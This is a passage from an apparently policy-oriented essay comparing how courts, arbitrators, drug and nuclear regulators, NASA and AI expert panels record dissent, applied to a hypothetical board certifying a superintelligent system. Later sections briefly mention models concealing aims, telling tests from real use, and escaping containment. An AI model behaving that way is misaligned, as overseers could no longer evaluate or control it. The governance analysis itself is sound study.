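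The interviews also show that a judge may stay silent because the disagreement matters. A chamber of three judges can dismiss a complaint as inadmissible only if all three agree, and about 94 per cent of chamber decisions end this way. If one judge objects, the reporting judge has to prepare a full ruling on the merits, which takes more work and carries more legal weight. One judge admitted to accepting some dismissals because they expected to lose on the merits and preferred a dismissal to a binding judgment they thought was wrong. Outsiders would not have known about the disagreement, because the dismissals were unanimous.

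In cases before the full court, objections can change the result. If a reporting judge's draft fails to win a majority, the court's president may reassign the case to the judge who argued against it most convincingly, and the original author may turn the rejected draft into a dissent. But this depends on the judges debating the draft before they vote, which they could also do in a court that banned published dissents.

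Dissenters also need time to write. The court once struck down part of the election law eight months before a parliamentary election, and announced the ruling 19 hours after adopting it. The dissenters protested that they had not been given a proper chance to write their opinion. All nine judges brought up this case in their interviews, and the court has since agreed to allow at least a week.

*Disagreement on a Bench*, an earlier statistical study by the same researchers, Paulík and Vartazaryan, partly supports what the judges said. It found separate opinions in 39.4 per cent of the full court's rulings on the merits but only 4.3 per cent of the chambers'. Judges with more unfinished cases wrote fewer separate opinions. But the study found no sign that judges held back to protect relationships. Judges who did so would be expected to dissent more when they were about to stop sitting with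 the same colleagues, and the study found no such increase.

This seems to conflict with the interviews, in which judges worried about making work for the reporting judge. But that worry arises mainly when a chamber wants to dismiss a complaint as inadmissible. The statistical study excluded those dismissals, so it could not have detected dissents that judges gave up at that stage.

Nine volunteers cannot represent every court, and judges may describe their own motives too favorably. Their admissions of tactics and frustration are more credible than their claims to act from duty, because they had less reason to invent the admissions.

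### Dissents that favour the appointing side

Some judges dissent partly to advance their careers. Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, cite research showing that American appeals judges who hope for a seat on the Supreme Court dissent more often, to win favor with those who might appoint them. Other research suggests that elected state judges suppress dissents in death penalty cases because they fear how voters will react.

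The suspicion is stronger when one side in a case has chosen the judge. In the data on compliance with the Inter-American Court's orders, the state had appointed a temporary (ad hoc) judge in about 45 per cent of judgments, but ad hoc judges wrote the dissents in eight of the ten cases in which a judge opposed a remedy.

Investment arbitration provides more evidence. When a foreign investor brings a claim against a government, each side usually appoints one of three arbitrators, and the third presides. Van den Berg (2015), in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, revisits his earlier survey of about 150 awards and decisions. In 34 of them, or 22 per cent, a party-appointed arbitrator wrote a separate opinion. All 34 had been appointed by the side that lost at least part of the case. If appointment made no difference, the winning side's appointees should have written about half. *论国际投资仲裁中的异议意见制度*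 (2024), a Chinese article on these dissents, reports that the pattern has continued.

Charles Brower, an arbitrator known for his dissents, and Charles Rosenberg replied that 78 per cent of the cases had no dissent. They also argued that some of the separate opinions were harmless or even went against the appointing party, and that an arbitrator may simply share that party's outlook. This last point is serious because a sensible investor will look for an arbitrator who already reads treaties as investors do, and that arbitrator's dissent would be sincere but still predictable.

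Shared outlook is probably not the whole explanation. Peinhardt and Miller describe a survey experiment in which Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev found that arbitration professionals tend to favour the side that appoints them, whatever they believed beforehand. Culture does not seem to explain the dissents either. Peinhardt and Miller report that Kapeliuk (2022), in *Dissents in Investment Arbitration*, found no significant link between dissenting and an arbitrator's background in common or civil law.

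Peinhardt and Miller also examined arbitrators' careers after their first dissent, using data on all known investor–state arbitrators from 1993 to 2022. Dissenters were more likely to be appointed again by a party, but less likely to become a presiding arbitrator, a role that requires the trust of both sides. Arbitrators need not follow earlier awards, so a dissent has little chance of changing the law, but it can show parties where its author's sympathies lie. Most arbitrators do not use dissents this way. About 86 per cent of cases ended unanimously, which could not happen if every arbitrator always voted for the side that had appointed him or her.

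van den Berg doubts that these dissents improve awards. He says the threat of one can create distrust within a tribunal, and that some dissenters undermine the exchange of drafts. The majority revises its award to answer a draft dissent, and then the dissenter publishes a different text, so the majority appears to have ignored the objection. In *Siemens v Argentina* (2007), the award announced a unanimous decision, and two weeks later one of the arbitrators issued a separate opinion disagreeing on costs and on the appointment of a damages expert. Van den Berg is an arbitrator himself, and his complaints about drafts rest on what he has seen in practice, not on a count.

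This evidence is a reason not to let a developer nominate any members of a certifying board. If a developer's nominee would oppose nine in ten refusals, whether or not they were justified, the nominee's dissent from a particular refusal would give readers no reason to think the refusal was mistaken. Readers could still check any evidence in the dissent. A vote against the developer by the same nominee would be much more informative. Governments' nominees would raise similar doubts if their governments wanted a domestic company to succeed or a foreign rival to fail.

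Some leading arbitrators want to abolish appointment by the parties. Jan Paulsson calls the practice a "moral hazard", according to *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator* (2023), and van den Berg would prefer to have arbitrators chosen from a list. Brower, in *The Death of the Two Headed Nightingale*, defends the practice, arguing that a losing party is less likely to challenge the process if it helped choose the tribunal.

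Brower's argument is weaker for a certifying board. In arbitration, each side appoints an arbitrator, so the arbitrators' sympathies may roughly cancel out. A ruling on superintelligence would affect everyone, and a developer's nominee would have no counterpart chosen by the people who bore the risk. The developer could make its case through its own expert witnesses without a vote on the board.

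## Written dissents in the licensing of medicines, reactors and spaceflight

Later events seldom show whether a dissenting judge was right, but they may show whether a scientist was right that a drug does not work or an engineer was right that a seal would fail. The agencies that rule on medicines, reactors and spaceflight also must decide before all the evidence is in, so they resemble a certifying board more closely than courts do. These agencies record disagreement in very different ways, and there is little systematic evidence on how often their dissenters prove right.

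### How Europe's medicines committee votes

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the European Union. Its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) recommends whether to license each one, and the European Commission makes the legal decision. Each EU country appoints one committee member for a renewable three-year term, and the committee can add up to five more for their expertise.

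Under EMA's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024), members first try to reach a consensus. If they fail, a recommendation needs the votes of more than half of all members eligible to vote, with absent members counted in the total. A full committee has 32 votes, so a medicine needs 17, even if only the minimum of 22 members take part, in person or by proxy. Members with no conflict of interest must vote yes or no. If a licence does not get this majority, the committee's opinion is negative.

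The committee also needs an absolute majority to recommend suspending or withdrawing a licence. If 16 of the 32 members want a suspension, the committee does not recommend one and the medicine stays on the market, whereas the same split over a new medicine would keep it off.

Members who disagree must explain why in writing. This is stricter than the German court's rule, which lets an outvoted judge stay silent. The committee names the dissenting members in its opinion, attaches their statements and publishes their reasons. Members from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway cannot vote, but the committee records their positions separately.

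This design has the risky combination described in the judicial trilemma: governments choose the members, terms are short and renewable, and dissenters are named. Governments may not give members instructions that conflict with their duties, but the rules do not prevent a government from replacing a member whose votes it disliked. Governments probably have little temptation to do this over most medicines, but they could have more when the applicant is an important national company.

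EU law places similar duties on two specialist committees. Under *Article 8 Evaluation procedure* (2020), the committee that drafts opinions on gene and cell therapies for the CHMP must mention in each draft any divergent positions and their grounds. CHMP members can then read the minority's arguments before they vote. Under *Article 107q* (2020), the committee that monitors medicines after licensing must do the same when it makes recommendations based on a safety study. Those recommendations can lead to the suspension of a licence.

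According to EMA (2025), the agency publishes a summary of a positive opinion on the Friday after the meeting. The full assessment report, with any divergent positions attached, appears about two weeks after the Commission's decision. The Commission can therefore read a dissent before it decides, but doctors and patients see it only after the medicine is licensed.

A company that disagrees with the committee's opinion can ask for a re-examination. A different member then leads the assessment, which covers only the points the company raised and the data the committee originally had. An outvoted member cannot ask for a re-examination, so the procedure can correct an unjustified refusal but not an unjustified approval.

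Open splits seem uncommon. EMA's *Minutes CHMP meeting 23-26 February 2026* (2026) records consensus on a series of new medicines, including the refusals of a drug for Rett syndrome and another for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. One reason may be that the committee works through its objections long before it votes. It sent the maker of one insulin a list of questions in January 2024 and adopted its opinion 25 months later. Companies can also withdraw an application that is going badly, which probably removes some of the cases most likely to divide the committee.

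The CHMP sometimes approves a medicine over objections. Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin, reports that the committee approved vinflunine, a treatment for bladder cancer, by a majority vote. The bulletin mentions the vote in a list of approvals it considered poorly supported.

### A licence that had to be renewed

The CHMP reversed its opinion on ataluren, sold as Translarna, within months. The drug treats some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles. EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Translarna (ataluren)* (2014) reports the committee's first opinion, a negative one adopted that January. The company asked for a re-examination, and in May the committee recommended a conditional licence, according to EMA's *Positive opinion on the marketing authorisation for Translarna (ataluren)* (2014). Since a re-examination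 cannot use new data, members must have weighed the same evidence differently.

A conditional licence, which the company must keep renewing, allows a medicine onto the market with less complete data than usual because patients have an unmet need. EMA reported that the committee recommended against renewing Translarna's licence in September 2023 and confirmed that view in January 2024 after another re-examination. The Commission then asked the committee to look again. EMA's *Translarna* records that the Commission let the licence lapse on 28 March 2025 because nobody had confirmed that the drug was effective. By then, Translarna had been on the market for more than ten years.

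The committee's last opinion was closer to its first than to the approval in between. This does not show that any particular dissenter was right, and failing to confirm that a drug works does not prove that the drug is ineffective. But the need for renewal mattered, because the company had to satisfy the committee again. Under an ordinary licence, critics would have had to assemble a majority to withdraw it.

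### Eteplirsen and disagreement inside the FDA

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a senior official rather than a voting committee decides whether to approve a drug. Reviewers in medicine, statistics and other disciplines write separate assessments. The agency may also ask a panel of outside advisers to vote, but it does not have to follow their advice.

The FDA's best-known internal dispute concerned eteplirsen, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The main trial had only twelve patients. The drug is meant to help the body make dystrophin, a protein that muscles need, but in a later study the average dystrophin level rose only from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of normal after 48 weeks. In April 2016 the agency's advisers voted 7 to 6 that this kind of evidence was not enough for accelerated approval, which relies on an early sign of benefit.

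Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen over the objections of Ellis Unger, a senior official who reported to her. Unger thought the drug's effect on dystrophin was too small to predict any benefit, and he appealed through the agency's procedure for scientific disputes. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, reviewed the appeal and also considered the evidence inadequate. FDA Commissioner Robert Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the agency approved the drug in September 2016. It published the competing memoranda, so readers could compare Unger's objections with the replies.

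Because of the appeal, the head of the agency had to consider the dissent before the approval. A judge cannot force such a review by writing an opinion. But the appeal did not settle who was right. The FDA required the company to run another trial, which was still unfinished years after the approval. The CHMP refused the drug in 2018, but its refusal was another expert judgment on much the same data and did not test whether patients benefited.

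Disagreement at the FDA is common. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined the published files on all 174 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015 and found at least one disagreement in 42 of them, or 24 per cent. In 12 cases the disagreement was about whether to approve the drug at all. More often it was about which patients should receive the drug, what warnings it needed or what further studies the company should do. Most disputes were between disciplines or with managers, and only about 12 per cent were among reviewers in the same discipline.

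The reviewers closest to the data were more likely to object than the people in charge. Medical reviewers took part in six of the disagreements over approval and opposed the drug in five, while office directors took part in five and never opposed approval. One employee filed an unsolicited review of a heart drug, sacubitril-valsartan, but the assigned reviewers rejected its conclusions.

MacGregor and colleagues did not check whether the disputed drugs later caused more safety problems. Such a check would be hard to interpret because 11 of the 12 drugs whose approval was in dispute came with a requirement for further study or a plan to manage risks. Doctors might therefore find more problems with these drugs because they were looking harder, even if the drugs were no more dangerous. The files also cover only approved drugs, so they cannot show how often a reviewer was right to oppose a refusal.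 The FDA had also begun to replace its separate reviews with a single integrated one, which could leave out the disagreements.

### What the FDA's advisers add to their votes

The FDA usually agrees with its outside advisers, and when it overrules them, it is usually to approve a drug they voted against. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* covers 207 votes on initial approvals between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's decision differed from the vote in 25 of them. It approved 20 drugs that the advisers had voted against, and the other five never reached the market despite a favourable vote.

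*Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* found that advisers explained 990 of 1,021 votes on cancer drugs, so these meetings are rather like a court whose judges all give their own reasons. Advisers described the choice as difficult in 92 of the explanations. Of those 92 votes, 35 were for approval, 46 were against and 11 were abstentions. One adviser who was "on the fence" would have preferred a scale from 1 to 10.

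A vote count does not show this kind of doubt. In *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, 136 votes came from people who had expressed uncertainty, and 385 from people who had not. The uncertain group voted against approval 56 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the others. But 43 of the uncertain group's votes were in favour, roughly one in eight of all votes for approval. The odds of opposing the majority or abstaining were about seven times as high for uncertain members as for the others.

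A dissent on a technical panel may therefore mean something different from a dissent in court. A dissenting judge is usually convinced that the majority is wrong, while an adviser who votes no may think only that the evidence is insufficient. That is a good reason to vote no if the certifying board's standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, but readers will not know it was the reason unless the adviser writes it down.

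### Vogtle after Fukushima

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has up to five commissioners, who serve renewable five-year terms and publish their votes. On 9 February 2012 they voted 4 to 1 to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first such approval in more than thirty years. The Chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against.

Less than a year earlier, a tsunami had cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors had melted down. An NRC task force had since recommended safety improvements. Jaczko wanted the licence to require the owners to complete the improvements prompted by Fukushima before starting the new reactors, and said he could not support a licence issued "as if Fukushima had never happened". The other commissioners replied that the NRC could order improvements later and need not hold up the licence for them.

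In March 2012 the NRC ordered plants, including the new units at Vogtle, to prepare for a long loss of power and to improve the monitoring of spent fuel. The majority's approach therefore gave Jaczko at least some of what he wanted, but not the guarantee he had asked for. Opponents challenged the licence in court and lost in 2013. The two reactors entered commercial service in 2023 and 2024. A few years without an accident are little evidence for or against his warning, which concerned rare disasters.

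Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have no vote on a licence, but they can file a differing professional opinion, a written objection to an agency position on a technical or policy question. A panel not involved in the original decision examines the objection, a senior manager decides what to do, and the employee can appeal. Employees can also refuse to concur with a document the agency is still preparing.

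Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the Californian coast, used the procedure in 2013 to argue that nearby faults might shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He wanted it shut down until the owner had shown that its safety equipment would survive. The NRC rejected his objection and then, in 2014, his appeal, and no earthquake has since tested his claim. The procedure entitled him to an answer but not to a shutdown while he waited, and the plant kept running throughout.

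### Feynman's appendix

The evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* took off in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against the launch. They feared the rubber seals in the boosters would not work properly in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the senior officials who made the final decision never heard about the disagreement. A seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

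The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. He signed its report, but threatened to remove his name unless it included his *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, which the commission published as an appendix. This was closer to a concurring opinion than a dissent, since he accepted the commission's account of the accident.

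Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He pointed out that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also criticised managers for treating earlier flights with damaged seals as evidence of safety, when the damage showed that the seals were not working as designed.

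The shuttle programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two fatal losses, which allows a test of these numbers. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39 per cent; at 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. Few dissents in any field receive such clear confirmation, which was possible here only because Feynman had recorded numerical estimates and NASA flew the same kind of vehicle many times.

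### NASA's formal dissent process

The space shuttle *Columbia*, the second to be lost, broke up in February 2003 after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing. During the flight, engineers had asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. NASA later wrote a formal dissent procedure into its rules for managing programmes.

At NASA, a person who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it despite disagreeing, or file a formal dissent. If they file a dissent, the two sides jointly write an account of the agreed facts, their positions and what each recommends. The next level of management then decides, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator. Writing the account jointly makes it harder for dissenters to exaggerate the other side's position, as Justice Jackson complained that dissenting judges do.

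Before the shuttle *Discovery* flew in July 2006, NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, put on record their recommendation against launching, because foam might still break off the tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and *Discovery* returned safely. They had chosen not to appeal because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. They therefore distinguished the risk of losing the vehicle from the risk of losing the crew.

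A later dispute concerned Artemis II, the first crewed flight around the Moon since 1972. When NASA tested its Orion capsule without a crew in 2022, pieces of the charred heat shield broke off during the return to Earth. NASA concluded that trapped gas had cracked the material. In December 2024 it announced that Artemis II would keep the heat shield already installed but take a different path through the atmosphere.

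Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the problem well enough to fly. In January 2026 the Administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited him and other outside experts to question the engineers, and then endorsed the plan. Camarda remained opposed. He had left NASA by then and got this hearing because Isaacman offered it, not through a right to dissent. Four astronauts made the flight in April 2026 and returned safely, but one safe return is only weak evidence against Camarda's warning.

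### Courts and agencies compared

| Body | Who may dissent | Published? | Must anyone respond? | Can someone suspend the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts that allow dissents | Judges on the case | Yes, usually with names | No | Rarely; a later case may overrule it |
| CHMP | Committee members | Yes, with names, after licensing | No | Yes |
| FDA | Reviewers and managers | Often, if the drug is approved | Yes, after a formal appeal | Yes |
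| NRC commissioners | Any commissioner | Yes, with names | No | Yes |
| NRC employees | Any employee | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, but filing does not do so |
| NASA | People working on the programme | Not routinely | Yes | Only before launch |

Courts limit dissent to the judges who decide the case. That makes sense when every judge has read the same arguments, but in a technical organisation the person who noticed the fault may have no vote. The Thiokol engineers had none because they worked for a contractor, and an analyst on the certifying board who had found a failed test might not have one either.

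None of these arrangements reliably combines publication with a duty to respond. Voting members of the CHMP and the NRC can publish their objections, but their colleagues can outvote them without replying. NASA and NRC employees can demand an answer, but outsiders may never see the exchange. The eteplirsen case came closest to having both, because Unger's appeal required a decision from Califf, who had to consider the objection but not accept it, and the FDA then released the documents.

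The lack of publication also makes it hard to judge whether dissent improves safety, because nobody outside NASA can compare flights that drew formal dissents with flights that did not. People remember the Thiokol engineers because *Challenger* exploded, but mostly forget O'Connor and Scolese because *Discovery* returned safely. A fair count would avoid this survivorship bias by including the warnings that came to nothing and recording how large a risk each dissenter had claimed.

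An agency can reverse a licence without waiting for a new lawsuit, which gives it a clear advantage over a court. A regulator can take a drug off the market or order a reactor to shut down, although it cannot undo harm already done. A launch leaves less room for correction, because the crew depends on the heat shield during the return. The certifying board could suspend a permission to build at any point before the developer switched the AI system on. After that, suspension would work only if people could still control the system, and the member who doubted the containment had questioned whether they could.

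## How AI oversight bodies record disagreement today

Agencies that license medicines and reactors have had decades to work out how to handle dissenting experts. The main expert bodies on AI are much newer, and none can license or forbid a system. They matter here because a certifying board would probably recruit from the same pool of experts and might copy these bodies' rules.

These bodies draw on a small pool of experts. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns about superintelligence, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and sits on the European Union's. If all three bodies reach the same conclusion, readers should not count it as three independent findings.

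### The EU's panel of sixty

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. The European Commission's AI Office enforces those rules with advice from a panel of independent experts. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members serve two-year renewable terms and may not work for an AI provider.

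The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert lets the Commission demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request safety measures. The AI Office can close the alert without taking any of these steps.

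The panel's founding rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), set a different threshold for each of the panel's powers. The thresholds for a full panel are as follows.

| Members in favour | What they can do |
|---|---|
| 3 | Request a public-interest hearing with outside groups, which the Chair may then ask officials to organise |
| 20 (one third) | Authorise a request for a developer's documents |
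| 31 (simple majority) | Issue a qualified alert |

A minority can therefore do more than write an objection. If 20 members suspect a danger that the other 40 dismiss, the 20 can ask for evidence, whereas a judge who loses the vote normally cannot reopen the investigation. But the AI Office may refuse. If it agrees, only the member leading that piece of work and two contributors may see the documents. The other members who asked for the evidence would have to rely on what those three told them.

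The AI panel can issue an alert about a dangerous model only if more than half of its 60 members agree, so 30 are not enough. Europe's medicines committee has a similar threshold for suspending a drug, but it must publish the reasons of members who disagree. The AI panel's regulation does not require this, but it does not prohibit minority statements either.

The regulation leaves voting to the panel's own rules of procedure, which the European Commission must publish. The Commission's web page for the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists the members and their declarations of interest but not the rules of procedure, so readers cannot tell from it whether an outvoted member may record or sign an objection. The page also mentions a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping human control, but not what the members concluded or whether they agreed.

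The members adopt the rules by simple majority, but only on a proposal from their secretariat and with its agreement. They therefore need the consent of the Commission's own staff, who run the secretariat, to give themselves a right to dissent.

The rules must also cover voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This saves time on a panel of 60 part-time experts, but it makes dissent harder, because a member with doubts has to interrupt a decision that would otherwise pass. Nobody can tell afterwards which members agreed and which were too busy to read the draft.

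The judicial trilemma applies to these experts because their terms are renewable. Secret votes would protect them less than they protect judges at the EU's Court of Justice, because the Commission decides whether to renew an expert's term and its staff would probably know how each expert had voted, even if the public did not. Secrecy might still protect the experts from AI companies that could employ them later.

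Any published dissent would also have gaps. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions promptly, except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. The same exceptions would presumably apply to a minority statement, and an objection to a model's safety may well depend on the developer's unreleased test results.

### A footnote in the International AI Safety Report

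The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what advanced AI can do and how it could cause harm. Governments asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out its original procedures, which contain the clearest right to dissent in any of these bodies.

The Chair has the final say on the content, including the wording. An advisory panel of experts nominated by governments comments on drafts, and the Chair and the secretariat try to bring its members to a consensus. If they fail, the Chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

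This differs from a judicial dissent because the panel members have no vote. The Chair is more like a single judge who must let advisers record their objections. The procedures do not specify whether the footnote carries the member's name, how long it can be or whether the Chair must reply. Because governments nominate the panel, a footnote could express a government's position as easily as a scientist's, much as the Inter-American Court's ad hoc judges tended to side with the states that had appointed them.

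The right to have dissenting views noted may also have lapsed. The 2024 procedures covered only the first report and its interim version, and required a review before any further edition. The UK government (2025) confirmed that the first full report followed them. In July 2025, the UK government's summary page, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still stated that the report could note dissenting views. But the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a review process in which reviewers comment on a draft and the writers use the comments "where appropriate", without mentioning notes of dissent.

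The second edition instead has a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that support it. This is understandable, since more than 100 experts contributed, but the disclaimer does nearly the opposite of a dissent. It lets every contributor distance themselves from any sentence, and readers cannot tell whether anyone objected to a particular finding.

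The report does describe uncertainty in the field. For example, it lists a slowdown, continued progress at the current pace and dramatic acceleration as plausible paths for AI by 2030. But this doesn't show whether the experts who worked on the report disagreed about which was most likely. A certifying board that described uncertainty only in this way could publish a balanced account of the research without disclosing that its members had voted 7–2.

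### "Broad consensus" at the United Nations

The UN's AI panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly resolution that created it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has detailed provisions on conflicts of interest and geographical balance but none on voting or minority views. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on more detailed principles. Oweke notes that the panel's leaders now have to work out its rules. On the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, member governments decide the rules.

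The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains the panel's first findings and came out in July, about four months after the panel first met. It describes the panel's mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. It presents its content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. It does not define "broad", and neither does the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which also uses the word.

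The report also lists questions on which the panel cannot yet reach confident conclusions, such as whether AI's help with individual tasks will make whole economies more productive. It explains that forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about how quickly businesses will adopt AI and how much new work it will create. This helps readers see what evidence would narrow the disagreement. But the explanation covers economists in general, so readers cannot tell which side any panel member took.

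A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it for smoothing over disagreement. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that the panel is valuable because it can show where. They want it to state how it handles minority positions and how much agreement counts as a consensus. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

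They overstate their case slightly by quoting the report as noting that "no member endorses every point", when the actual disclaimer just doesn't require members to endorse every point. All forty could agree on everything, or a third of them could reject the chapter on security. The disclaimer's main weakness is that readers can't tell which is closer to the truth.

Tucker and colleagues also ask the panel to publish summaries of its meetings and records of its deliberations. This goes further than the courts that publish dissents, which still deliberate in private. Panel members would lose the freedom to compromise and change their minds, which defenders of secrecy value. The panel could publish minority positions without disclosing its deliberations.

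They also ask whether governments can filter the panel's findings, as they can with the IPCC's summaries, which governments approve line by line. According to the United Nations, the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, which at least partly answers this concern. So if the panel's reports play down disagreement, the most likely reason is how its members work. The members can still change that before the first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

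### Reviews of developers' own reports

Much of the evidence on whether a particular model is safe comes from the company that built it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

Developers sometimes publish an outsider's criticism alongside their own assessment. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might pursue aims of its own and help cause a catastrophe. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the report. Like a judge writing a concurring opinion, METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument for that conclusion.

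A company is more likely to invite and publicise a voluntary review if it expects the reviewer to accept its main conclusion, so a series of favourable reviews would be weak evidence about how often qualified outsiders disagree.

### Minority text in an AI constitution

One recent proposal borrows directly from constitutional courts. Some developers train their models on a written "constitution", a document setting out the values and limits the model should follow. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, consider how a country could write one for a publicly backed national model, with Denmark as their example. Citizens would suggest and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on the text. The committee would give each provision one of three labels:

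- **Settled.** Deliberation has produced a text that nobody materially objects to. Most provisions should be settled, and those based on human rights always are.
- **Contested.** People still disagree in good faith after deliberation, and their views follow their social position. The document then contains a main version and one or more minority versions, and records who proposed each and why.
- **Underdetermined.** The document deliberately leaves the question open until someone uses the model in a particular setting. The main example is a model that operates in countries with conflicting laws.

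In a contested provision, the minority text has the same standing as the main one, unlike a judicial dissent, which is never binding. The proposal lets those who train and deploy the model decide how it should handle the disagreement. The model might present the range of reasonable views, follow the main version unless a deployment calls for another, or refer the question to a person.

The same committee would draft both the majority and minority versions, because Beltoft and colleagues fear that a separate body would write systematically worse minority texts and the minority would lose through poor drafting. Courts instead let dissenters write for themselves. That seems safer when the majority has a reason to make the objection look weak, although NASA takes a middle way by having both sides write a joint account.

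Proponents of keeping the losing text give three reasons. First, it makes revision easier, because the next committee starts with an alternative that someone has already worked out. Second, it is more honest than implying an agreement that doesn't exist, and it keeps the losing group involved. Third, it lets outsiders see whether the same people lose every time, and so check whether one group has captured the process.

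They support the first reason by citing the dissents of constitutional courts, which later majorities can adopt "and sometimes do". A rough estimate from US Supreme Court figures is that overrulings vindicate only about one dissent in fifty. Minority text in an AI constitution might be adopted more often, because the committee would have to reconsider every contested provision at each scheduled review, whereas a court has to wait for a suitable case.

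The record of courts and tribunals supports the third reason more strongly. Van den Berg could detect the pattern among party-appointed arbitrators only because they had written separate opinions. Nobody could do the same for the EU's Court of Justice, whose judges don't publish separate opinions.

Beltoft and colleagues tested their process in a computer simulation, without training a model on the result. Each run had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, which could handle 20 items a round. In one type of attack, dishonest citizens claimed that every provision they reviewed was contested. Few harmful provisions got into the document, but the false claims filled the committee's queue. On average, the committee recognised only 46 per cent of the genuine disagreements, compared with 83 per cent when the dishonest citizens tried to insert harmful provisions. An expert body that allowed anyone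 to file a dissent would need enough staff to read every dissent, or some way of screening them.

The simulation also assumed that all the developers, who held half of the committee's seats, were honest. When developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer and at least three-quarters of the citizens were dishonest, almost everything in the document was typically harmful. The process's robustness therefore depends on that assumption, which a board judging a developer's own product could not make.

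### Disputes that evidence could settle

The committee would label a provision contested only if the disagreement over it met three criteria. The disagreement must persist after informed deliberation, belong to a constituency (a recognisable group of people) and not just to individuals, and be about values. Beltoft and colleagues exclude factual disputes that evidence could settle. The person proposing the label must show that all three criteria are met, which is meant to stop the committee from using the label to avoid hard decisions.

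The objections of the certifying board's two dissenters would fail at least two of these criteria. Whether tests can reveal a system's concealed aims and whether the containment would hold are both factual questions. The dissenters would also be giving their own professional judgement, not speaking for a group.

The exclusion makes sense for a constitution, because a document that gives both sides equal standing will mislead its readers if evidence can show that one side is wrong. But the rule applies regardless of when the evidence will arrive. The UN panel warns of an "evidence dilemma", in which proof of a danger may come too late for governments to act on it. The dispute over containment might not end until someone switches the system on. More testing might not settle the dispute about concealed aims either, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real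 use more often.

Some disagreements on the board would be about values. Two members might agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent but disagree on whether anyone may impose that risk on the public. If their views reflected a wider division, such as one between countries that expected to profit from the system and those that did not, the provision setting the acceptable risk could qualify as contested.

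Even then, the board could not give both answers equal standing. A model's answer to a moral question can include several views, but the board has to decide whether the developer may build the system.

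## What a citable dissent would add to a certification of superintelligence

Suppose a certifying board votes 7 to 2 to let a developer build its superintelligent system. One dissenter doubts that the tests can reveal concealed aims, and the other doubts that the containment will work. The board publishes both dissents in full so that later panels, courts and governments can cite them. Whether this would do any good depends on which benefits of judicial dissent still apply when the question is about a machine instead of the law. Any probabilities for such a board are guesses that help show how the argument fits together.

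### Which benefits carry over

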